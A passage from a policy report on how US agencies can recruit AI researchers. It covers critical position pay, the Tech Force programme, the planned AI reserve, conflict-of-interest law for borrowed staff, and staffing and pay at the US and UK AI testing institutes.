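Agencies have used critical position pay for far fewer than 800 posts. In 2025, OPM had authorised it for 65 posts in 15 agencies, but only nine of those agencies used it, for 25 people in all, according to OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026).

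OPM blames its own earlier regulations. They set the usual maximum at EX-II, which is $228,000 in 2026. An agency could go up to EX-I only in "exceptional circumstances", and above it only in "rare circumstances" with the president's written approval. The regulations defined neither phrase. The president's approval wasn't necessary, because George W. Bush had delegated that power to OPM's director in a 2006 executive order, but OPM left the delegation out of the regulations it wrote two years later. In OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026), director Scott Kupor said that no earlier administration had sought and obtained the president's approval to exceed EX-I.

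This explanation has some merit, because few managers would complete a long application for little or no extra pay. Under the old usual maximum, critical pay gave a GS-15 employee at most $30,800 more than the ordinary cap. It gave nothing extra to an ST researcher in a certified appraisal system, who could already earn $228,000.

But regulations can't explain why agencies left 40 of the 65 authorised posts unused, because OPM had already given them permission to pay more for those posts. Some of the posts may have been vacant or no longer needed, and some agencies may have lacked the money or a suitable candidate.

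### The 2026 rule and memorandum

OPM changed the regulations on 26 August 2026. The default maximum is now EX-I ($253,100), and an agency no longer has to show exceptional circumstances to reach it. OPM's director can approve higher rates in writing after consulting OMB, without asking the president. The limits of 800 and 30 positions and the legal test have not changed.

Applications still take some work. Kupor (2026), in *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*, told agencies to gather market data and check with their budget offices before applying. On the application form, agencies explain what else they have tried, such as bonuses or direct hire, and why it was not enough. One application can cover a group of nearly identical posts. For pay above EX-I, though, the agency must also show that the person is exceptionally well qualified and that lower pay would not secure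 them.

The salary is also less secure and less flexible than it looks. Staff on critical pay get no locality supplement, and their salary counts toward the yearly ceiling on total pay, so an agency may have to defer any bonus. The agency also reviews the rate every year and can reduce it.

The first large use of the power came on 29 May 2026, when Trump approved critical pay of up to $400,000 for as many as 400 posts in national security investment programmes. The White House memorandum, *Approving Critical Position Pay Authority for National Security Investment Workforce*, refers to investment, engineering, financial and legal staff who will help to secure critical minerals and other essential supplies. It doesn't mention AI researchers. An engineer who assesses investments in chip factories might qualify, but someone who trains models would not fit the memorandum's stated purpose.

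The 400 posts count toward the government-wide 800 once OPM approves them. If agencies fill all 400 and keep the 65 older posts, 335 remain for everyone else, including AI researchers. An AI agency would have to apply under the ordinary rule, which sets no maximum above EX-I. OPM could in principle approve more than $400,000, but it may be reluctant to exceed the president's salary, which is also $400,000.

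It is too early to tell whether the new salaries will attract people. Northey (2026), in *Trump ups ante for recruiting feds who can secure critical minerals*, doubted that even $400,000 would easily draw experts from Wall Street. Agencies must report their 2026 figures to OPM by the end of January 2027.

### A worked example: 300 senior researchers

Suppose a lead agency starts a 1,000-person AI effort and asks OPM to let it pay each of its 300 senior researchers $400,000. Suppose also that the investment programmes use all 400 of their posts and that the 65 older posts continue. If OPM approved every application, the agency could pay all 300 researchers above EX-I, but only 35 posts would be left for the rest of the government. The project's other 700 staff would need some other exception or would stay on ordinary terms.

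The 300 salaries would cost $120 million a year. Each is $146,900 above EX-I, for a total of about $44.1 million. OPM reached the same figure when it estimated the cost of filling 300 of the investment posts. Compared with paying everyone at the GS cap, the salaries would cost about $60.8 million more a year, before higher pension contributions. This extra cost is small next to a training run costing billions of dollars.

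The offer would be competitive on salary alone, since it is above the average salaries in the 2025 filings for technical staff at both OpenAI ($292,115) and Anthropic ($387,500). But average stock compensation of about $1.5 million brings OpenAI's package to about $1.79 million a year. Because that average overstates typical pay, the table also shows a lower estimate of about $792,000, which includes only a third of the stock.

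| Yearly salary for each researcher | Cost for 300 | Share of $1.79 million package | Share of $792,000 package |
|---|---|---|---|
| $197,200 (GS cap) | $59 million | 11% | 25% |
| $253,100 (EX-I) | $76 million | 14% | 32% |
| $379,650 (top of the DHS cyber system) | $114 million | 21% | 48% |
| $400,000 (critical pay in this example) | $120 million | 22% | 50% |

Even at $400,000, a researcher would earn between about a fifth and a half of the private package. Over four years, the gap would be about $1.6 million on the lower estimate and $5.6 million on the higher one. It could be larger for senior researchers, because the stock average covers all of OpenAI's employees.

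Closing the gap completely would cost the agency another $418 million a year on the higher estimate. A multibillion-dollar project might afford that, but no agency could easily defend paying 300 people more than four times the president's salary. Letting recruits keep their private stock would do more for them than another $50,000 in salary. OPM plans a similar arrangement for the investment posts, using the leave-of-absence route from its Tech Force programme.

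### What else an agency needs

A higher pay ceiling helps only when an agency has a candidate to offer the salary to. DHS hired about 59 people through its cyber system between October 2022 and April 2023, roughly eight a month. At that rate, hiring the 300 researchers would take about three years. By then, many of the skills the project first looked for could be out of date.

Recruiters would therefore be important. GAO found that DHS used the cyber system for broad announcements rather than for advertising specific posts. That can work well for entry-level jobs, where many applicants could do the work. Senior AI researchers are few, and most already have good jobs, so an agency would usually have to identify them individually and persuade them to join. Its recruiters would need to know the field well enough to distinguish leading researchers from those who are only well paid. They would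 also need to know what rival employers were offering, which is information OPM requires for pay above EX-I.

The salaries also need funding, which Trump's memorandum does not provide. It applies only as far as Congress has appropriated funds. An agency with a fixed staff budget would have to leave about one other GS-15 post empty for each researcher it moved from the GS cap to $400,000.

A separate DHS bonus scheme showed that extra money can be wasted when managers fail to decide which employees they most need to keep. CISA received more than $138 million between fiscal years 2020 and 2024 to retain staff with specialised cybersecurity skills. The department's inspector general found that CISA had not targeted the bonuses narrowly or kept proper records, and that it had made $1.4 million in improper back payments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Agency Wasted Federal Funds for Staffing,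 Watchdog Finds* (2025). FedScoop's *DHS watchdog finds mismanagement in critical cyber talent program* reported that some of the money went to employees without critical cybersecurity backgrounds.

A pay power is still useful, because even a skilled recruiter with a good budget will lose many candidates if the salary stops at $197,200. But an agency that already recruits well can gain far more from the same power than one that must first build a hiring office. Critical position pay also has an advantage for a project starting in 2027, since an agency can apply for it at once. A new pay system like the DHS one could cover all 1,000 staff, but Congress would have to authorise it and the agency would then have to design it, which took DHS seven years.

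### Fairness to colleagues

The most obvious objection is that two people on the same project could earn very different salaries. A security engineer at the GS cap might protect the work of a researcher earning twice as much. The project needs both of them, and the engineer may resent the difference enough to leave.

One reply is that technology companies also pay a few specialists far more than their colleagues and still keep most of their staff, and that without the higher salary the researcher might not be there at all. I think this is only partly convincing for critical pay, because of how the law defines need. An agency can support an application with evidence of rival offers, so an equally able employee who never looked for another job has a weaker case and may be paid less.

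The DHS system handles this better. It puts all the staff it covers on one scale, and fair salaries among colleagues are one of its stated goals. A single pay system for the whole AI project would probably cause less resentment than 300 individual exceptions.

Kiran Ahuja, then head of OPM, said that DHS's ability to pay cybersecurity staff more put other agencies at a disadvantage, Nextgov reported. Critical pay could have the same effect, because Kupor's guidance allows agencies to use it to recruit from one another. An AI project could easily fill some of its posts with the few AI specialists other agencies have, but this would not increase the number in government. OPM (2024) drafted a bill to move cybersecurity staff in every agency off the General Schedule and into a common system. A similar law for AI staff would put agencies on more equal terms, though they would still compete for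 the same small group of people.

### Favouritism and pay cuts

Discretion over pay also gives managers room to reward friends or political allies. Once OPM has granted permission, the 2026 rule leaves the decision to use critical pay to the agency head's "sole and exclusive discretion". OPM and OMB review each application, and OPM must report to Congress each year on how agencies use the power. Agencies supply each recipient's name and salary for that report. These checks should catch a plainly unqualified recipient, but are less likely to reveal that a manager passed over someone better.

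The CISA bonuses suggest that loose rules and poor records are at least as common a problem as favouritism, and they are easier to fix. The inspector general made eight recommendations, including tighter eligibility rules, better records and a single office in charge. CISA accepted all of them, according to ExecutiveGov.

Pay cuts are a more serious concern for a hazardous project. An agency can reduce critical pay after an annual review, and OPM's model agreement allows a cut for "other management reasons". A researcher's pay could drop from $400,000 to $197,200, and the rule gives them no right to appeal. They might therefore hesitate to report a dangerous model or contradict a manager about a test result.

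The rule leaves other legal protections in place, and federal whistleblower law generally bars managers from cutting pay in retaliation for reporting a danger. But the researcher would have to bring a case and show that the report contributed to the cut. Agencies may adapt the model agreement, so a lead agency could remove the vague clause and commit in writing to a short list of reasons for cutting pay.

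## Temporary staff from industry: Tech Force and the AI reserve

Even at $400,000 a year, an agency would pay a frontier researcher only a fraction of what a company does. Researchers give up much less if the agency borrows them for a limited time and they can then return to their employers. A researcher who swaps the average OpenAI salary in the 2025 filings for the GS cap loses about $190,000 in salary over two years. They also miss any new stock grants, but they may be able to keep the stock they have already earned.

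US Tech Force brings technologists into federal agencies for one or two years. The government is also preparing an AI reserve, which would call on outside experts in an emergency.

### US Tech Force

OPM launched Tech Force on 15 December 2025 and planned to hire about 1,000 people a year to work in software engineering, AI, cybersecurity, data analysis and technical project management. OPM recruits and assesses the candidates, but the agencies appoint them, pay them and choose their projects, according to *US Tech Force*, a brief from the Institute for Law & AI. The programme mainly seeks people early in their careers, because only 7% of federal employees are under 30.

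About 30 companies signed up as partners, including Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They can provide training, consider former members for jobs and nominate their own employees for temporary service. OPM later announced nine more partners, among them Scale AI and Cognition AI.

Despite these partnerships, few Tech Force members are on loan from a company. Most are young engineers in fixed-term federal jobs. The exceptions are experienced managers, who take unpaid leave from a partner company to lead the teams. In late May 2026 the programme's director, Kevin Hennecken, expected the first of these managers to start within a week and had a little over 15 more in the pipeline, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026).

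Hiring has been slower than OPM planned, although it has sped up:

| Date in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| Mid-April | OPM had offered agencies more than 700 candidates |
| Late May | about 200 hired, 10 of them at work |
| June | about 60 at work |
| Mid-November | about 500 at work |

Kupor's November count of 500 is half the goal of 1,000 for the first cohort (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026). OPM had hoped to fill that cohort by September. Still, 500 people in 11 months is quick by federal standards. DHS took about three years to reach 189 employees under its special cyber pay system.

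Much of the delay came between selection and the first day of work. In late May, the Department of Housing and Urban Development had only just begun background checks on the people it had selected. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, complained of lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs a federal cloud security programme, wrote in an August post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult, and the post led to a temporary suspension from work, FedScoop reported.

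Funding may be another obstacle, since Congress had not given the programme its own budget when LawAI examined it. LawAI pointed to the Presidential Management Fellows, an earlier programme in which OPM also chose finalists and left agencies to hire them. Over its last ten years, an average of half the finalists never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and slow hiring probably drove some finalists away.

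Tech Force members mostly modernise government computer systems. Their projects include building applications, cleaning up data, moving services online and introducing AI tools. War Force, a branch for the Defense Department, recruits software engineers, according to OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* noted that a June 2026 executive order told OPM to expand the programme's cybersecurity hiring.

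There is no public evidence that any of the 500 are frontier researchers. A national AI effort would also need good software and security engineers, and Tech Force could supply some of them. But the programme has hardly tried to recruit senior researchers from frontier laboratories, so it has not yet tested whether any would leave for two years.

### What happened to earlier programmes

The government has tried several short-term technology programmes before. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI began an "AI talent surge", which brought about 250 people into agencies in its first year, by LawAI's count. In February 2024 DHS announced an AI Corps, a central team that helped the department's agencies use AI. It eventually hired about 50 people.

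Neither programme had long to produce results before President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. The following month, agencies began dismissing large numbers of probationary staff. Recent recruits were among the easiest employees to remove because they were still on probation. It is unclear how many of the 250 are still in government, or how much of the AI Corps remains.

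The Obama-era US Digital Service, which had brought in engineers for short tours, became the US DOGE Service, and the General Services Administration closed 18F, its in-house software consultancy, in March 2025, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). The government has lost more than 16,500 people in IT roles since Trump returned to office, according to FedScoop, so Tech Force has so far replaced about 3% of them.

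Tech Force also rests on executive action, which the next president could reverse. A member who started a two-year term in November 2026 would finish shortly before the January 2029 inauguration, but a change of policy could affect the cohorts starting in 2027 and 2028. A company's employees would have some reason to worry about this before taking leave, although they would have a job to return to.

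### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

An emergency calls for a different kind of borrowing because an agency might need a specialist for three weeks at very short notice. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, orders a reserve of AI experts from outside government. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), which contains the memorandum's text, also directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers and OPM's new talent programmes to bring in technical AI staff.

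The memorandum gave OPM 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, in coordination with DHS. The deadline is weak because OPM could meet it by starting work, without enrolling anyone. The memorandum also does not set the reserve's size, budget or members' pay.

Little was public until 1 December, when OPM briefly put a draft recruitment site online at scout.gov. A spokesperson said staff had published it by mistake. Wolfram (2026), drawing on reporting by The Washington Sun, writes in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* that the draft described volunteers who would keep their day jobs. In emergencies, they would advise the Defense Department on where advanced models are reliable and where they fail.

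Applicants would have to be US citizens with security clearances. If they must already hold a clearance when they apply, the reserve would exclude most frontier researchers, who have never needed one. The requirement would matter less if OPM sponsored applicants for clearances after they applied.

The Institute for Law & AI had proposed a more demanding model, a pre-cleared reserve corps whose members would train together regularly and receive pay and job protection like that of military reservists. The draft site seems to describe something closer to a list of advisers. This would be cheaper and simpler, but people who have never worked together would have to learn each other's methods during the crisis. An employer could also refuse to release a volunteer when its own systems were in trouble, a conflict the institute expects.

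The Institute suggested four possible homes for the corps: the White House, the Energy Department, DHS and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It left the choice to the government. For staffing purposes, each has a different advantage:

- A White House office could get quick decisions from other agencies, but much of its staff would leave with the president.
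- The Energy Department can grant its own clearances and has laboratories where reservists could train on classified computers.
- DHS has the most experience of civil emergencies and could draw on its cyber pay system for some permanent staff.
- NIST has people who test frontier models and can therefore judge applicants well, but it has much less experience of classified operations.

Trump gave the task to OPM instead. OPM knows the hiring rules better than any of the four, but it has no AI laboratory or emergency operations centre, so another agency would have to train and direct the reservists.

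Supporters of the administration have suggested a similar addition to Tech Force. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes a part-time Tech Force Reserve and a new authority for hiring highly qualified AI experts. Critics accept the need for outside help but doubt that it can replace permanent staff. Wolfram reported that Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists called temporary advisers a "band aid".

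### Four legal routes for temporary staff

An agency that wants to borrow a researcher needs a legal basis for the appointment, and none of the existing ones suits an employee of a frontier AI company very well.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research and development centers and some non-profit organisations. Loans normally last up to two years and can be extended to four. The home institution can keep paying the researcher while the agency reimburses some or all of the cost. Agencies can therefore get around federal pay limits, and the National Science Foundation has used the IPA to pay some visiting scientists more than the federal maximum. But the act excludes for-profit companies, so an agency could not borrow an engineer from Google on these terms.

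Agencies can also appoint experts and consultants, including people from companies, for temporary or occasional work. These appointees may not do work that regular employees already do, supervise the agency's staff or make final policy decisions. They could advise on a dangerous test result but not run the testing team. The ban on doing employees' work becomes more awkward as an AI effort grows, because each permanent researcher the agency hires leaves less work that a consultant may do.

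Tech Force uses Schedule A, part of the excepted service. Schedule A has no such limit on the work, so a temporary recruit can do the same job as a permanent one. However, the agency must pay the whole salary under its own pay rules and cannot share the cost with the company.

Special government employee status concerns ethics rules rather than hiring. It covers people who an agency estimates in advance will work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. A few hours of work generally count as a full day. They may keep drawing a salary from their company, which regular federal employees may not do if the money is for their government service. According to the draft site, reservists would probably have this status. Elon Musk held it while he worked on the Department of Government Efficiency in 2025.

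Each reservist can work at most 130 days a year, and a working year has about 260, so an agency would need at least two reservists to keep one post filled all year. The limit would rarely matter in a month-long crisis, but it rules out using reservists as the main staff of a model-training project.

None of the hiring routes is fast enough for an emergency unless the agency has prepared the appointments in advance. The Institute for Law & AI found that even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months, so it also recommends contracts with companies and research organisations that keep experts on retainer. A contractor's employee is not subject to federal hiring rules or most of the criminal conflict-of-interest rules, though the contract should include its own restrictions.

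### Conflicts of interest

Borrowed staff usually still have money in the industry they came from, and often have a job waiting there. The main restriction on these conflicts of interest is a criminal statute, section 208 of title 18. It bars federal employees, including special government employees and those on IPA loans, from participating personally and substantially in a government matter that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests.

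The statute also counts the interests of a spouse, a minor child, an employer, and any organisation where the employee has arranged a job or is negotiating for one. It covers contracts, investigations and decisions about a single company, as well as rules aimed at a small group such as frontier AI developers, but not broad policy that affects the whole economy. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it was wilful.

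Ethics officials can deal with a conflict in three main ways. The simplest is recusal, in which the employee stays out of the affected matters. This would be easy for an OpenAI manager who is modernising housing databases, but it does not work when those matters are most of the job. An agency can then refuse the appointment or insist that the employee sell the asset that creates the conflict.

A forced sale could bring a large tax bill, so Congress lets employees postpone the capital gains tax if the Office of Government Ethics issues a certificate of divestiture before the sale. The employee must put the proceeds into Treasury securities or a diversified fund within 60 days, and the tax is then postponed until they sell the new investment. This relief isn't available to special government employees, or for unvested stock, because the employee has no shares to sell.

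The third possibility is a waiver, in which the official who appoints the employee decides in writing, after full disclosure, that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the person's work. The decision therefore depends on the judgment of someone who wanted to hire that person. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI as a special government employee, received a waiver in 2025 that let him keep some AI-related investments. Diversified funds are exempt automatically, as are small holdings of publicly traded stock, ordinarily up to $15,000 when the company is a party to the matter.

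### Leave of absence with stock

Tech Force raised a problem under another criminal statute, section 209, which bars outside pay for government work. If a manager's restricted stock units vested (turned into shares) during federal service, the company might appear to be paying a government employee.

OPM called this an "existential challenge", because almost anyone it wanted to recruit from industry would have such stock. It argued that the units were a reward for past work at the company, even if they vested later. In March 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) largely agreed, in an opinion on managers who take unpaid leave for one or two years. The vesting of units earned before government service does not violate section 209 "as a facial matter", according to the summary accompanying the Office of Government Ethics' *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026).

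The argument is reasonable if the company awarded the stock on standard terms before anyone discussed federal service, because it is then hard to see the vesting as payment for that service. A special grant made just before the leave would be much more suspicious.

But the opinion settles only whether managers may receive the stock. Under section 208, they still have a financial interest in the company, and usually a job there to return to. A manager on leave from OpenAI therefore could not take part in deciding whether an OpenAI model was safe to release, even if they owned no shares.

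Ethics specialists have questioned the arrangement for this reason. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked why the government was replacing its former workforce with people who might be "beholden to an outside employer", as reported in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). In August 2026, CREW asked OPM's inspector general to investigate Kupor's financial interest in a company he had promoted as a Tech Force partner, according to its *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest*. The complaint does not establish wrongdoing, but the programme is more vulnerable to such doubts because OPM chooses both the partners and the recruits.

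### A researcher with $5 million in stock

The lead agency might want a safety researcher to take charge of testing a frontier company's models while the researcher owns $5 million in vested shares of that company. If the shares were worth $1 million when the researcher received them, selling them would produce a gain of $4 million.

The size of the holding almost rules out a waiver. If a bad test result delayed a model and cut the company's value by 2%, the researcher would lose $100,000, about half a year's salary at the GS cap. Few officials could credibly call that loss too small to matter. Recusal would keep the researcher from working on tests of the company's models and probably on any safety standard for frontier developers. It might also have to cover some decisions about rivals, since blocking a competitor's model could directly benefit the company.

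The remaining option is to sell. At the top federal rate of 23.8%, the tax on the gain would be about $952,000, and a California resident could owe the state several hundred thousand dollars more. A certificate would let a regular employee postpone the federal tax, but a reservist would owe the full amount at once, for perhaps a few weeks of service.

| Arrangement | Federal tax due now | Could test the company's models? |
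|---|---|---|
| Regular employee, keeps the shares | none | no, without a waiver |
| Regular employee, sells with a certificate | none | yes, if no other ties remain |
| Reservist, keeps the shares | none | no, without a waiver |
| Reservist, sells the shares but keeps the company job | about $952,000 | no, because of the job |
| Tech Force manager, on leave with unvested stock | none | no, because of the job and the stock |

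Missing later growth in the shares often costs the researcher more than the tax. If the shares doubled after the sale, the researcher would miss a gain of $5 million, or more than 12 years' pay at $400,000, less whatever the new fund earned. The shares could also fall, and a cautious researcher might welcome a reason to diversify, but someone who works at a frontier company usually expects its value to rise.

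The researcher might also have to wait months for the company to allow a sale, and stay away from its models until then. Even after selling, they would normally need permission to work on a case involving an employer they had left within the past year.

An agency can avoid some of these conflicts of interest by matching people to work. The researcher could design tests for cyberattack skills in open models, or help secure the government's own computers, without making decisions about a former employer's product. Recruiting reservists from several companies would also give an agency more people to choose from. If five companies supplied equal numbers, an incident at one of them would exclude about a fifth of the reserve, or somewhat more if it affected rivals' interests, though a fault common to every frontier model could exclude nearly all of it.

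### Current knowledge against independence and memory

The best argument for borrowing staff from industry is that knowledge of frontier AI goes out of date quickly and most of it is inside the companies. A researcher who arrived from a laboratory last month would know how current models are trained and which safety tests their developers consider unreliable, but a permanent official who left one three years ago may not. Researchers who return to their companies may also bring back a better understanding of national security risks.

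Temporary staff may favour their company without being bribed or even noticing it. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and colleagues, in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had, on average, pursued their cases more aggressively. Being tough may have helped them show their skill to future employers.

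Someone on leave from an AI company has less reason to show off in this way, because they already know which employer will take them back and which colleagues would resent a damaging report. I therefore think the patent study is the better warning for Tech Force's managers, though neither study looked at people with guaranteed jobs. Recusal helps with decisions about the company a person is on leave from, but that person will still remember what they learn about its competitors.

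Short terms also make it hard for an agency to build its own knowledge. In a project with 1,000 staff on two-year terms, about 500 would leave every year. If each newcomer needed three months to become useful, the agency would spend an eighth of its staff time on learning the job. It could also lose the only people who remembered why an earlier test had failed or why someone had added a safeguard.

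LawAI suggests letting successful Tech Force members move into permanent posts without competing again, as Peace Corps volunteers already can. This would keep some experienced people, mostly young engineers with little stock to give up. A lead agency would still need permanent staff who could question a temporary expert's advice. It would be safest for those permanent staff to make the decisions about particular companies.

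## The American and British AI testing institutes

Permanent officials can question a temporary expert's advice only if they know the technology themselves. Since 2023 the United States and Britain have each tried to build a civilian team with that knowledge inside an ordinary government department. Both teams test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or biological design. They depend on companies' cooperation because neither can order a company to change or withhold a model. They recruit from the same profession under different personnel rules, and by 2026 the British team was more than three times as large as the American one.

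### Money and staff at the American centre

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's orders, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It is part of NIST, the department's measurement laboratory. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026.

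The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy news site Transformer, gives a 2026 total of about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It puts British funding at almost six times the American figure. Together, the comparisons imply a UK budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

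There seems to be no public headcount for the centre over time, but its budget sets a rough limit. If each employee costs $250,000 a year with benefits, $15 million would pay for 60 people and leave nothing for computing power or offices, so the centre probably employs a few dozen. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan gave it 17 tasks, including security research, voluntary standards and evaluations of foreign models, so the yearly allocation comes to less than $600,000 per task.

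The centre could have lost most of its staff in early 2025. That February, the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, according to Lawfare. Most of the centre's staff were still on probation, Fortune (2025) reported, so the dismissals could have effectively closed it. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the same month, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. She had reached agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release.

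The institute survived, but any new AI agency would be just as exposed after its largest round of hiring, when most of its staff would still be on probation.

### Fast hiring with an ordinary salary ceiling

NIST has better hiring powers than most civilian agencies. It recruits for the centre under direct-hire authority, which avoids the veterans' preference rules that slowed Tech Force. It also has its own pay system, which groups General Schedule grades into broad bands and ties raises to performance. A manager can therefore offer a young engineer a good starting salary without fitting the job to a narrow grade.

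But the system does not raise the maximum salary. In February 2026, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) advertised a salary of $121,785 to $197,200, the top of which is exactly the General Schedule cap. NIST's *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist* (2026) offered the same range. Two months earlier, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed $120,579 to $195,200 for an AI research scientist. A job writing technical guidelines for the partnerships team paid less, from $85,447 to $187,093, according to NIST.

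Some of the entry requirements suit AI well. The Frontier Assessment post, which involves measuring what American and foreign models can do, requires experience in machine learning or software but no degree, so a self-taught engineer could qualify.

The terms of employment are less attractive. The February appointments are temporary and can last up to four years. NIST can also require a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the employee "advances the public interest", a phrase that covers much more than performance. A researcher leaving a secure job would have to trust managers who might be replaced before the year ended.

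### Clearances and citizenship at CAISSI

The centre does not appear to publish what share of its work needs a clearance, but its job notices give some indication. NIST says applicants for the cyber post must already hold a Top Secret clearance with SCI access because the job requires immediate access to classified intelligence. The notice for the Frontier Assessment post lists no clearance requirement, although the job includes work on national security risks.

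At least one of the centre's six teams therefore needs some cleared staff. The chemistry and biology team also evaluates effects on national security, so some of its work may be classified. Other work, such as measuring how well AI systems perform in ordinary workplaces, probably needs no clearance.

The cyber requirement mainly suits people from the military, the intelligence agencies and their contractors. Letting recruits start work on unclassified tests would greatly widen the pool of candidates for later posts, but it would not meet an immediate need for someone who can read intelligence.

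Citizenship is a tighter limit because it applies to every employee, cleared or not. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, employees must be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco. CAISI could not employ any of the 40 non-citizens in the earlier illustration of 100 researchers, even to test a model that anyone can download.

NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentioned guest researchers and collaborations with non-profit organisations as other ways to work with the centre. These arrangements might bring in some people whom the centre cannot employ, but they are a poor basis for a large permanent team. By 30 September 2026, none of the six teams was hiring.

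### Burns, Fall and an acting director

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job. Mitchell's sources said instead that the department selected someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. The two accounts may describe the same week, since new federal employees often complete their paperwork after they start.

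The reason for Burns's removal is uncertain. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to go in a different direction, and thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic. Talks about how the Pentagon could use the company's models in classified settings had broken down, and the government had labelled it a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic had also hired several former Biden officials, including Kelly, which may have worsened relations, Fortune (2026) reported. The Post's explanation fits these circumstances well, but the department has not publicly given it as the reason.

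Burns had given up his job at Anthropic. Mitchell's account does not mention whether Burns had also sold or forfeited any stock in the company, but federal ethics rules would have made it very hard for him to keep shares and still oversee tests of Anthropic's models.

His loss of salary is easier to estimate. If Anthropic paid him the $387,500 average in the 2025 visa filings, and the centre paid the highest salary in its adverts, he would have taken a cut of about $190,000 a year. Unlike a Tech Force manager on leave, someone who resigns has no guaranteed job to return to.

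The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. The administration did not disclose why, NDTV reported. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*, but in April the department's spokesperson had announced Fall as the "next Director" without mentioning a limited term.

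In August, Representative Ro Khanna asked the commerce secretary to explain the departures of Burns and Fall. His letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), cites public reports that the White House forced both men out. The evidence for this is much stronger for Burns. For Fall, the letter also cites Axios, which described his departure as a resignation.

Arvind Raman, NIST's director since 30 June, also became the centre's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but had not done so by 8 November, almost 16 weeks later.

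### Reports to the White House and a halt to publishing

The centre formally reports to NIST's director. In the autumn of 2026 the administration asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office too, according to two former officials in the ABC News report, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

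The centre had already lost some control over its results. In May the Commerce Department removed a web page about its testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, Transformer reported.

The halt was not complete. In July NIST published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, by the centre and its British counterpart. The two bodies found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna complained specifically about the lack of published results on Chinese propaganda and censorship in such models. The Action Plan had told the centre to study this and publish evaluations where appropriate.

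This affects recruitment as well as public knowledge. When the centre was seeking an AI research scientist in December 2025, it listed research papers among the team's work. Six months later, someone who had applied partly for the chance to publish would have had good reason to doubt that the job still offered it.

### How Britain pays its researchers

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the government launched it as an institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations staff.

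Britain also has a standard pay framework for government technologists. The AI Security Institute's technical posts are outside it because they require deep expertise in frontier AI, according to the institute's mid-2026 job advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. The exemption covers the role, so applicants do not need to show exceptional personal merit to benefit, whereas American critical position pay requires it.

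The institute pays a civil service base salary and adds a technical allowance, which staff can spend as they like. The table shows the range for each level, converted at an assumed $1.35 to the pound.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total | Total in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £37,150 | £27,850–£37,850 | £65,000–£75,000 | $88,000–$101,000 |
| 4 | £44,195 | £40,805–£50,805 | £85,000–£95,000 | $115,000–$128,000 |
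| 5 | £58,040 | £46,960–£56,960 | £105,000–£115,000 | $142,000–$155,000 |
| 6 | £71,525 | £53,475–£63,475 | £125,000–£135,000 | $169,000–$182,000 |
| 7 | £71,525 | £73,475 | £145,000 | $196,000 |

The allowance makes up about 43% to 53% of pay at every level. Without it, the most senior researchers would earn less than half as much. The institute also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension, or about £20,700 a year at the top level, but contributes nothing on the allowance.

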